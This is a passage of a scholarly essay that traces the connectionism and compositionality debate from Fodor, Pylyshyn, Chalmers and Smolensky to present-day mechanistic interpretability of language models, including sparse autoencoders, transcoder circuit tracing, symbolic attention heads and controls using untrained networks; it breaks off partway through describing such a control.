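In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) accepted that thought is systematic but disputed the inference from this to a conclusion about all networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn had shown that a small network with one node for each concept cannot build complex meanings out of simple ones, and had then stated that the same is true if each node is really a pattern over many units. Since every network uses either single units or patterns, if their argument were sound, no network could have representations whose meaning depends on their parts.

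Chalmers argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, if sound, would show that no neural network can have compositional representations. Everyone in the debate agreed that this conclusion is false, since a network can implement a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can have such representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant to exempt implementations, but Chalmers could find nothing in their argument that did so. He compared them to a scientist who proves that life could not have arisen on any planet and, when someone mentions the Earth, replies that the Earth is an exception. He thought any change to the argument that exempted implementations would probably exempt other networks too.

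He also considered reading the argument as applying to all systems without classical constituents, whether or not they are networks. That version automatically exempts networks that implement classical systems. But it depends on the assumption that only classical constituents can support complex meanings, which the connectionists denied.

Other critics disagreed about how much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument remained. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had made numerous attempts to represent structure, so the main disagreement could not be over whether to have structured representations. Eric Lormand, in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, held that the argument fails but that the networks Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers had offered as counterexamples do not refute its conclusion.

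Chalmers traced the error to an assumption that every concept has its own fixed units. If "John", "loves" and "Mary" each have fixed units, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" activate the same ones. In a distributed code, the pattern for a concept can change with context, so it can also encode the concept's role. One of his examples was Elman's 1990 network, in which the same word affects the hidden vector differently depending on its place in the sentence.

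Some of the codes in the other networks are anchored to particular units. The logic network always represents the connective on unit 8, and Piercey and Dawson's kinship network always represents the family on units 0 and 4. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does apply to these codes. Neither task required them to move between units, however, because the connective and the family play the same part in every problem.

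### Components that are not physically there

Smolensky argued that symbolic rules only approximate the numerical processes underneath, and that these processes also explain where a network departs from the rules. Two of the six cases support him. The words that Bullinaria's damaged network lost first were mostly those nearest a border in the hidden space, and a list of pronunciation rules would not have predicted them. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found that their network remembered the first letter of a string better when that letter also affected the likelihood of letters in the middle. A program that stores the first letter and retrieves it later would not need the middle letters to depend on it.

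A classicist can accept such results and say that real implementations are imperfect. The harder question was whether numerical processes could handle structure at all. Smolensky answered it with the tensor product representation, published in full in 1990. It codes a word in a role by multiplying each number in the word's code by each number in the role's code, with one unit for each product. Each unit then adds up its products for all the words in the sentence.

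A toy version needs four units. Let John be (1, 1), Mary (1, −1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved (1, −1). Unit 1 holds the first number of the name times the first number of the role, unit 2 the first times the second, unit 3 the second times the first, and unit 4 the second times the second:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
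| Mary as loved | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **"John loves Mary"** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mary as lover | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| John as loved | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **"Mary loves John"** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The two sentences have different totals, so the code distinguishes them. Averaging pairs of units also identifies the lover. Units 1 and 2 average to the first number of the lover's code, and units 3 and 4 average to the second. For "John loves Mary" the averages are 1 and 1, which is John's code.

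Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the network's representation of a sentence does not contain the representations of its parts. When the network represents "John loves Mary", its four units have the values 2, 0, 0 and 2, and the pattern for John as lover, (1, 1, 1, 1), does not occur anywhere in them. Fodor and McLaughlin called such components "imaginary". Unlike a classical symbol, a component that exists only in the analyst's arithmetic cannot cause anything, so it can't explain why the system treats related sentences alike. The decomposition is also not unique, since (2, 0, 0, 2) is the sum of (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), and of infinitely many other pairs.

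Tim van Gelder (1990) distinguished two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, a complex representation contains tokens of its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. In functional compositionality, general and reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from it, but the whole need not contain them. The four-unit code is functionally but not concatenatively compositional. In their objection, Fodor and McLaughlin assume that a process can act on the parts only if the whole contains them.

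The toy code shows why that assumption is doubtful. Reversing the signs of units 2 and 4 turns (2, 0, 0, 2) into (2, 0, 0, −2), which changes "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". This works for every pair of names, because reversing those signs swaps the codes for lover and loved. Fixed weights of 1 and −1 can do this, and no unit ever represents "John" on its own. A physical property of the sum causes the right result. The sum can be split in many ways, and the weights also determine which split matters to this network, since they treat the lover and loved roles consistently.

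Among the six cases, Elman's networks come closest to functional compositionality. A noun's hidden vector varied with the noun's role, but Elman saw this in plots and did not build a procedure that recovers a sentence's words from the network's final state. The logic network's rule for modus ponens does not qualify even by van Gelder's looser standard, because the combination of bands is the same whichever letters the argument contains.

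Fodor and McLaughlin also raised an objection that does not depend on whether the components are real. They granted that someone might wire a network to be systematic, but argued that the same architecture would equally allow a network that can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent some unrelated thought, or "the last of the Mohicans". They thought the task was to explain "how systematicity could be necessary".

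Chalmers answered that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. He argued that the relevant test is whether a system that develops under any normal conditions ends up systematic. He conceded that connectionists had not shown this, because they had no adequate account of development. Classical architecture has a similar gap, though, since a programmer can write a grammar that permits "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John". Something besides the use of symbols has to rule such grammars out.

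### Turning active sentences into passive ones

The same paper describes an experiment, first published in 1990, on whether a network can respond to the structure of a sentence without first taking the sentence apart. The experiment used 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John". The active sentences were all the combinations of five possible subjects, five verbs and five objects.

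Chalmers encoded each sentence as one vector using a recursive auto-associative memory, a design by Jordan Pollack. Each word has a code on 13 units. The network takes the codes for three words on 39 input units, passes them through 13 hidden units, and is trained to reproduce the 39 input values at its output. When it succeeds, the 13 hidden activations hold enough information to rebuild all three words, so they can serve as a code for the group. An active sentence takes one pass, while a passive sentence takes three: one for "is loved", one for "by John" (each padded with an empty symbol), and one that combines "Michael" with the two resulting vectors.

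He then trained a separate network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, to convert the vector for an active sentence into the vector for its passive. He trained it on 75 of the pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. When he passed its output through the decoder, he got the correct passive sentence in all 50 cases. Training in the opposite direction, from passive to active, also gave 100% accuracy on new sentences.

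Chalmers's network must respond to something that sentences with the same structure have in common, because memorising 75 pairs would have left it no better than chance on the rest. Chalmers accepted that a network which always unpacked the sentence into words before working on it would only implement classical processing. But his network went straight from one compressed vector to the other, and he took this as a direct counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin.

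The perfect score does not show that the encoding network could generalise, because that network had already trained on all 250 sentences. When Chalmers trained it on a random sample of them, it generalised only to a limited extent. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* later traced this weakness mainly to how he had coded the words, and reported that a different coding gives 100% generalisation on his original sentences.

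Robert Hadley argued in 1994 that none of six connectionist models, including Chalmers's and Elman's, had clearly shown that it could use a word in a grammatical position where the word had never appeared in training. His criticism holds for Chalmers's experiment. Each name is the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random training set of 75 would include about 15 of them, and the network had almost certainly seen every name in every position. Elman's later test addresses the criticism more directly. His network learned to expect "boy" as an object although the word had only appeared as a subject in training.

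The transformation also may not have been holistic. Chalmers gave the network no separate step for extracting words, but its 13 hidden units could have learned to do something similar, just as taking two averages recovers the lover from the toy code. Clustering the hidden vectors, or correlating them with the subject's name, could have shown whether they did. Chalmers's 1993 argument relies on the network's design and score and includes no such analysis.

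### Sixteen facts and no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, shifted the argument from the structure of a thought to whether a network has individual thoughts at all. They focused on what they called propositional modularity, the everyday assumption that beliefs are separate states, each with a meaning and each able to cause things on its own. For example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he actually used.

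Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Eight input units coded the animal and eight coded what it has. Training ended when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also answered correctly on two propositions it had not seen, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

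Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network to judge 16 propositions true or false, and could find no part of it that held the belief that dogs have fur. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each of them helps to store many propositions, so they thought it made no sense to ask which stored proposition the network had used on a given occasion. They then trained a second network on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and they could not identify any part of the difference as the new belief. They concluded that the networks which believe that dogs have fur have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe, although common sense treats people who believe it as a natural group.

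The comparison between the two networks is weaker than the rest because it lacks a control. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three versions of NETtalk had completely different weights after learning the same words. To attribute the differences to the extra fact, one would need to know how much two networks differ when they learn the same 16 facts from different starting weights.

The choice of facts also matters. All 16 follow from one regularity, which is that a proposition is true when the animal and the feature are of matching kinds (dogs and cats with fur, paws, fleas and legs, or fish with scales, fins and gills). The hidden units are necessary because this is "exclusive or" again: "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" are true, while "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs" are false. A network that learned the regularity would not need to store 16 separate items, and it would get the two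 new propositions right. Unrelated facts, such as where Henry's car keys are (another of the paper's examples), might be stored more separately. One could test this by retraining a network to reverse a single answer and counting how many other answers change.

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best models of human memory, and if they are theories of thinking rather than of how thinking is implemented, then beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist. Smolensky had compared the move from symbolic to connectionist theories to the move from classical to quantum mechanics, which arguably kept most of the old objects. Ramsey and colleagues thought a better comparison was the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Physicists abandoned that theory and stopped believing the fluid existed.

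They also noted that critics such as Fodor and Pylyshyn might welcome the argument. Someone who is sure that beliefs exist can accept that they would not exist if the networks were right, and conclude that the networks are wrong. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, raised a different difficulty. Quantum physics fails to vindicate the everyday picture of medium-sized objects, but it does not follow that there are no tables. Similarly, even if nothing in connectionism looks like a belief, it does not follow that beliefs are unreal.

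### Clark and the cluster diagram

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for common features at the wrong level. Networks with different weights can have the same organisation when an analyst clusters their hidden activations, and the cluster analysis supplies the higher-level description that seemed to be missing. The matching cluster trees of the three versions of NETtalk are an example, and Laakso and Cottrell later measured this kind of similarity. Thornton described the hope that such analyses might link the symbolic and connectionist levels of description, but went on to question it.

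The answer to Clark is that a cluster diagram plays no causal role in the network. The network computes its output from one activation vector at a time and never uses the tree, which comes from comparing many vectors, often averages that never occur in the network. Some of the groupings in such trees do not even match the distinctions that the output depends on, as Bullinaria found with "give" and "gibe".

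This answer seems right about the diagram but not about everything a diagram can show. The valleys on a map affect how rivers flow, even though the map does not. If the output weights treat all the vectors in a region alike, then a vector's location in that region explains the output, and the same explanation works equally well for another network with different weights. The clusters in Dawson's second mushroom network meet this condition better than most, since every vector in a cluster produced the same output response. Elman's word tree had no comparable link to the output.

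Even so, clusters address only half of the argument, because they can give different networks something in common but do not give a network separate beliefs that act independently. Ramsey and colleagues had already considered a related suggestion, that the belief that dogs have fur is the hidden activation vector the network produces when given that proposition. They replied that people keep their beliefs when not using them, even when asleep, whereas a network has only one activation vector at a time and loses it when the next input arrives.

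They also considered identifying the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that vector. But a network's dispositions are not separable from one another, so there is still no way to say that Clouseau used his belief about the hotel and not the one about the train. They conceded that the discovery of a hidden system that stored each proposition separately would seriously undermine their argument. Clark later defended a form of realism about beliefs that he called "dog-legged", which Stich thought clever but did not accept.

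### How one result could serve both sides

Much of what the analysts found was compatible with both the classical position and Smolensky's. Classical theorists did not object to fine-grained features, and Smolensky expected both symbol-like groupings and departures from the corresponding rules, so very few patterns of activation would have counted against his view.

The implementation dilemma gave classicists the same freedom. The logic network's rule for modus ponens could count as a sign that the network implements a rule of logic, and the condition missing from it as a sign that the network does not really understand the inference. Dawson, Medler and Berkeley used the same analysis in 1997 to argue that a network can look classical inside without being a mere implementation. To choose between these readings, one needs to know what the rest of the network does with the pattern, and the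 analysts seldom tested that:

| Case | What the analysts found | Did parts combine as symbols do? | Did anyone test whether the network uses it? | Who cited it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | Clusters of vowels and consonants | No, it handles one sound at a time | Not for the clusters; Bullinaria traced output weights in a descendant | Churchland, for concepts as regions; classicists could call the clusters familiar features |
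| Elman's word prediction | Word classes; positions that vary with role, number and depth | Partly: similar clauses trace similar paths, but no part is a separate symbol | No, he inferred use from plots and predictions | Elman and Chalmers, against Fodor and Pylyshyn; classicists could cite the missing constituents |
| Finite-state grammars | Clusters that match grammar nodes, with traces of the path | No, a node has no parts | Not on the original networks; later work swapped activations in small transformers | Smolensky's side, for graded states; classicists, for the extracted machines |
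| Logic problems | A connective detector; a near-copy of modus ponens | No, the rule doesn't identify the letters | Dawson and Piercey removed units; Berkeley disputed the results | Berkeley, for symbols; Piercey and Dawson, against them |
| Mushrooms | Nine production rules matched to 12 clusters | Not shown: whole vectors matched whole rules | No, but a control network gave a different algorithm | Dawson, for production systems; connectionists could cite the default in the four-unit network |
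| Family trees | Units for generation and branch; a family code on two units | The family code transfers across questions, but the network only copies it | Piercey and Dawson predicted the effect of removing a unit without reporting a test | Piercey and Dawson, for subsymbols; classicists could cite the reusable family code |

Only Elman's sentences and Hinton's family trees put the same item into different roles, as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" do. Even a network that perfectly matched a finite-state automaton would not have shown the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, because the automaton's states contain no constituents. NETtalk and the mushroom networks classify things, and Chalmers listed categorisation among the abilities for which compositional structure seems relatively unimportant. A theory of those abilities could succeed without classical symbols and still not answer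 the systematicity argument.

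## What present-day interpretability repeats and what it adds

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now record, group and name the internal activity of language models, much as the analysts of the six networks did. Most also change that activity to see whether the output changes.

The networks that interpretability researchers study today have dozens of layers with thousands of units each. The mushroom network's unit 2, which responded to some edible mushrooms and some poisonous ones, would be typical in a language model, where most single units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more features than it has units, so it gives each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own unit, and the directions overlap. This is a kind of distributed representation, and it works because only a few features are present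 at any moment.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find those directions. Its input is an activation vector x from the model, and it computes

f = ReLU(W_e·x + b)

x̂ = W_d·f + c

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The vector f has many more entries than x. Each entry belongs to one direction, which is a column of W_d, and researchers call the directions features. The second line rebuilds x by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its entry in f. Back-propagation adjusts the weights and the constants b and c to minimise

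loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty on activity that pushes most entries of f to zero. The researcher sets its strength, λ. The columns of W_d are fixed at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

Suppose a model represents three topics with two hidden units, with football at (1, 0), rivers at (−0.5, 0.87) and music at (−0.5, −0.87). A text about football gives x = (0.9, 0). With b and c at zero, the encoder multiplies x by each of the three directions, which gives 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45. It then sets the negative values to zero, so f = (0.9, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds (0.9, 0) exactly. A banding analysis of the first hidden unit would do worse, because texts about rivers and music both put that unit at −0.45. The second unit would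 still separate them, but with thousands of topics no single unit would separate them all.

The sparsity penalty matters because other codes fit equally well. The three directions add up to zero, so (1.4, 0.5, 0.5) also rebuilds (0.9, 0) exactly. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.24 for this code and 0.09 for the code with one active topic. Fodor and McLaughlin had objected to Smolensky that a sum of patterns can be split in infinitely many ways. The sparsity penalty selects one split, though the model may not use the same one.

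The method also depends on few topics being active at once. A text about both football and rivers gives (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two directions. The encoder returns 0.5 for both, so it identifies the right topics, but the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a relative of this method called a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out in full. Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between words, and a block of ordinary hidden units then works on one word at a time. The transcoder learns to predict the output of those blocks instead of rebuilding its own input:

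a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum, over every layer k up to ℓ, of W_dec(k→ℓ)·a(k)

Here x(ℓ) is the activity entering layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the activities of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the block's predicted output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace near-copies in successive layers.

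Replacing the real blocks with the predictions gives a "replacement model". On an 18-layer test model, the replacement built with Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of cases. They tested it only on words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy words did not raise the score.

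### Old and new steps side by side

The procedure that Berkeley and his colleagues used on the logic network lines up closely with this one:

| Step | Banding analysis of the logic network | Feature analysis of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity | All 576 arguments, ten hidden units | A large sample of text, every layer |
| Separate it | By eye, from gaps in the plot of one unit | By training a second network to find directions across many units |
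| Name each group | Input properties shared by every pattern in the band | What the texts that activate the feature have in common |
| Trace its part in the output | Not in the original analysis | A graph of influences between features, then interventions |

Berkeley's names were better supported in one respect, because he could check all 576 arguments the network was trained on to see that every pattern in a band shared a property. No one can list all the inputs to a language model, so a feature's name depends on a sample of texts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes its short labels as very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail.

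Researchers have also automated naming more readily than the other steps. Gunay's program for banding analysis left naming to a person. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, then predict each neuron's activity from the explanation alone. They scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activity. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The score can show that a label is bad, which is harder to do from a person's impression of a cluster. But it tests only whether the label fits the inputs that activate the neuron, not whether it describes the neuron's effect on the output.

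*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders, which it classes as correlational. Like one of NETtalk's clusters, an autoencoder feature describes a regularity in the recorded activity, and it takes an intervention to find out whether the model uses it.

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, use a method even closer to banding. They cluster the activity levels of each unit separately and write the state of a small recurrent network as a string of cluster labels, one for each unit. In that notation, the combination of bands for modus ponens in the logic network would be AABAAAABBA. Their network learned to predict sequences in which the letters ABCD recurred, and a table matching strings to inputs correctly identified every input in the test set.

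They then replaced hidden states. When the network had read A and was about to predict B, they could swap in the state for B, supply C as the next input, and get D as the prediction. For large language models, where clustering every unit would take too much computation, they average the activity over all occurrences of a word or concept, as Elman did in 1990.

Wu and colleagues call their guiding idea the reflection hypothesis, which holds that a network's activity mirrors the regularities in its training data. Chater and Conkey had said nearly the same of Elman's word tree, as a reason not to be impressed by it. Wu and colleagues go further by replacing the network's states, which shows that its next prediction depends on those states and not only that they resemble the data.

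### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The clearest example of the whole procedure uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues gave this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas before answering. The model might also have used Texas as an intermediate step, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts.

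Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features and looked at which were active on this prompt. Some responded to Dallas, some to Texas and some to the word "capital". Others were easier to name by their effect on the output, such as "say a capital" features, which made the model more likely to name a capital, and features that made it more likely to say "Austin". They grouped features with related meanings and similar roles by hand.

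They then drew a graph of the influences between features. The strength of each link is

A = a × w

where a is the activity of the sending feature and w is the weight from it to the receiving feature, summed over the paths between them. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links. This is the same product of activity and weight that Sanger and Shultz used in contribution analysis, extended from one layer of connections to many. To make the sums exact, the researchers hold the attention patterns at the values they had on this prompt and add "error" terms for whatever the transcoder failed to predict.

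In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin". To use invented numbers, if the Texas features contribute 3 to a "say Austin" feature, the "say a capital" features contribute 2, and the threshold is 4, the total of 5 turns the feature on, but neither contribution would alone. The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so both possible explanations were partly right.

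The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited each group of features in turn by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its original value:

| Group inhibited | Effect on other groups | What the model said |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fell; "say a capital" hardly changed | Capitals of other states |
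| "Capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fell; Texas hardly changed | |
| "Say a capital" | | Something other than a capital |

They chose the groups and labels before running these tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Some of the agreement was automatic, however, because their method fixes activity up to a chosen layer, and any effect on features before that layer has to match the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

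The most informative test swapped features between two prompts. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" produced a similar graph, with California features in the middle and "Sacramento" at the end. Lindsey and colleagues then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut to Austin presumably still had some effect, but it was too weak to decide the answer.

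Piercey and Dawson never tried such a swap with the family code in their kinship network. The Dallas result is more interesting than that swap would have been, because the prompt did not mention Texas or California and no designer had built states into the network. Part of the model's internal representation can be replaced by another of the same kind, and the rest of the computation then uses the new part appropriately. Classical symbols are interchangeable in this way. Lindsey and colleagues could also change the answer by inserting features for places that are not US states, but these fit less well and sometimes had to be made more active, whereas a program can insert one symbol as easily as another.

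The result covers one prompt and a few variants, and the researchers chose it because it worked. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Automatic pruning cuts the nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but it still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. The neat diagram with Dallas, Texas and Austin appears only after people group what remains. That grouping relies on judgment, much as marking bands did.

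The graphs also did not show why attention moved information from one word to another, because the method held the attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to explain those patterns in terms of features and include them in the graphs.

### Variables in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make a more direct claim about symbols in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They searched Llama3-70B, a model whose weights Meta has released, for attention heads that handle abstract variables. An attention head is a component that decides which earlier positions are relevant to the current word and copies information from them.

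The task was to continue a pattern. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, all with the form ABA or all with the form ABB. For example, the right answer to "lamp river lamp, door seven door, stone green" is "stone". The words were random and any word could be A or B, so knowing which words go together did not help. The psychologist Gary Marcus and his colleagues had used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules. Llama3-70B gave the right answer 95% of the time.

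Yang and colleagues proposed that the model does this in three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" look from the third word of each example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on that word's place in the example instead of the word itself, which amounts to labelling the third word A or B.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look from the end of the prompt to these labels and predict the next one.
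3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word in the unfinished example that has the predicted label, and the model outputs it.

To find the heads, they compared pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. In "lamp river lamp" the last word is an A, and in "river lamp lamp" it is a B. They copied a head's output from one prompt into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other rule's answer. If the original answer was ahead by 5 points on the model's internal scale before the change and behind by 2 after it, the head would score 7. A head that passed on only the word would score about zero at that position, because the word was the same in both prompts. They found a small number of heads this way, in the expected order of layers and at the expected positions.

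For each of the three types, they then removed the highest-scoring heads one after another, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same effect. The effect therefore probably depended on which heads they removed, not just how many. The samples were small, with 20 prompts for finding the heads and another 20 for removing them.

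Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts. Outputs from the first two types of head were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but also somewhat when the word was the same, so they were not purely abstract. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model only approximates symbol processing, and suggested that this might explain why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason. Elman's vectors for "boy" had a similar mixture.

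Yang and colleagues conclude that language models did not need built-in symbols, contrary to what Marcus and others had claimed. But the models developed symbol processing of their own, and Yang and colleagues take this to vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that some form of it is necessary. This second conclusion has weaker support than the first, because finding one network that does a task with variables shows that networks can learn such mechanisms, but it can't show that no other kind of network could do the task.

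It is also unclear what the variables are. In both patterns, A is always the first word of an example and B the second, so a head that passes on "same as the first word" would behave identically to one that passes on "A". The variable may therefore be only a pointer to a position. A pointer is still closer to a classical symbol than anything the early analysts found, because the model uses it to fetch whichever word is at that position, whereas the logic network never had to fetch a letter.

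### Which training produces the variables

Yang and colleagues suspected that some features of the transformer, such as its built-in way of comparing words, might help it develop these mechanisms. Webb, who had also worked on that study, tested this with Li by training networks from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026). Their task had one complete example and one unfinished one, and their standard network was a 12-layer transformer.

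They measured the result by intervening on the network's activity. They averaged the activity at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 matched ABB prompts. On each new ABA prompt, they then subtracted the ABA average from the activity there and added the ABB average, without changing the words. The flip rate is the share of these prompts on which the network then gives the answer the ABB rule requires.

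The variety of the training data made a large difference:

| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |

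The last row is the most informative case. Every word was always an A or always a B in training, so the networks could find the answer by learning each word's role. They were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but their flip rate was still about zero. With a vocabulary of 100 words, such networks also failed when Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, though networks with larger vocabularies passed that test. Accuracy alone would not have shown the difference, just as it could not distinguish Dawson's two mushroom networks.

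The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed three properties of the transformer, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at 100% for two of the changed networks and was about 90% for the third. A network with no attention, only layers of ordinary hidden units with shortcuts between them, reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 training steps compared with the transformer's 20,000.

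The early analysts may have found so little that looked like a variable because of the data their networks were trained on, more than the networks' design. Elman's first word-prediction network had a vocabulary of 29 words and the logic network had four letters. Li and Webb's networks showed no sign of the mechanism at 50 words unless training continued long after they had learned the task. The comparison is loose, since the tasks were different and the new networks had millions of weights.

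The flip rate is weaker evidence for symbols than the mechanism's name implies. With two rules, the network needs to carry only one piece of information from the first example, which rule applies. A single hidden unit that was on for ABA and off for ABB, much like the logic network's connective detector, would give a flip rate of 100%. The evidence for something more general comes from the reversed roles and from a second task, in which the network had to give the attribute paired with a name. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the answer is "tall". Swapping the internal marker that links a name to its attribute changed the answer in 100% of cases when words had no fixed roles and in 44% when they did.

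Li and Webb also reproduced only part of the earlier result. Their transformers had symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two types. The transformers applied the rule by gradually rotating the activity at the last position so that the output layer could read the right word. Li and Webb think more varied rules might produce the missing heads, but they have not tested this. No one yet knows how the network without attention carries out the task.

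### How surveys tell the history

Several surveys connect this work to the 1980s, though they cover only part of the earlier research. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include Hinton's family trees and Elman's principal component analysis in the history of mechanistic interpretability. They also liken today's graphs of language models to the finite automata that Giles, Omlin and their colleagues extracted from recurrent networks. They trace sparse autoencoders instead to research on sparse coding, which began with models of vision in the 1990s. One of the papers they cite for this is by Lewicki and Sejnowski; Sejnowski had earlier clustered NETtalk's hidden units.

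Mueller and colleagues call Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's 1986 paper on back-propagation arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, because the three researchers inspected the trained weights and worked out what each unit did. Mueller and colleagues also mention Elman and methods for pruning networks and extracting rules. In their account, researchers had not yet taken up interventions because the networks were often small or simple enough to understand directly.

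The networks' small size is only part of the explanation. Nobody could read NETtalk's 80 hidden units directly, and Bullinaria's network had 300. Researchers also sometimes used interventions. The pruning method by Mozer and Smolensky that Mueller and colleagues cite ranks units by how much the error would rise without them, and Dawson and Piercey removed units from the logic network in 2001. But researchers did not routinely use such tests to check their interpretations.

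Neither history mentions NETtalk, contribution analysis or the banding studies. Other surveys start later still. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, trace the field to the study of vision models. They take their definition of a mechanism from Bechtel and Abrahamsen but do not mention that the pair had trained a network to judge logical arguments. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, begin their history with methods that explain single decisions of a trained model, and review work from 2018 onwards. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, want interpretability to learn from cognitive science, yet their history of network analysis starts with deep learning and leaves out the cognitive scientists who had already analysed networks.

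Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that language researchers criticised mechanistic interpretability for rediscovering methods they already used. Interpretability researchers have also rediscovered a much older finding about probes, the small classifiers they often train to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. Davies and Khakzar note that a sufficiently powerful probe, given enough data, can learn arbitrary labels whatever the model contains. Bullinaria had found the same problem when he gave random labels to the words in his model based on NETtalk.

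## Which old objections still apply

Six objections to the early analyses apply equally to analyses of language models. Since 2025, several studies have tested them with controls that the early analysts rarely used.

### Would an untrained network show the same structure?

Elman never compared his tree of word classes with one from an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the random weights from before training. They trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each model:

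- the trained model;
- the model with its original random weights;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a word occurred, instead of the word's usual vector.

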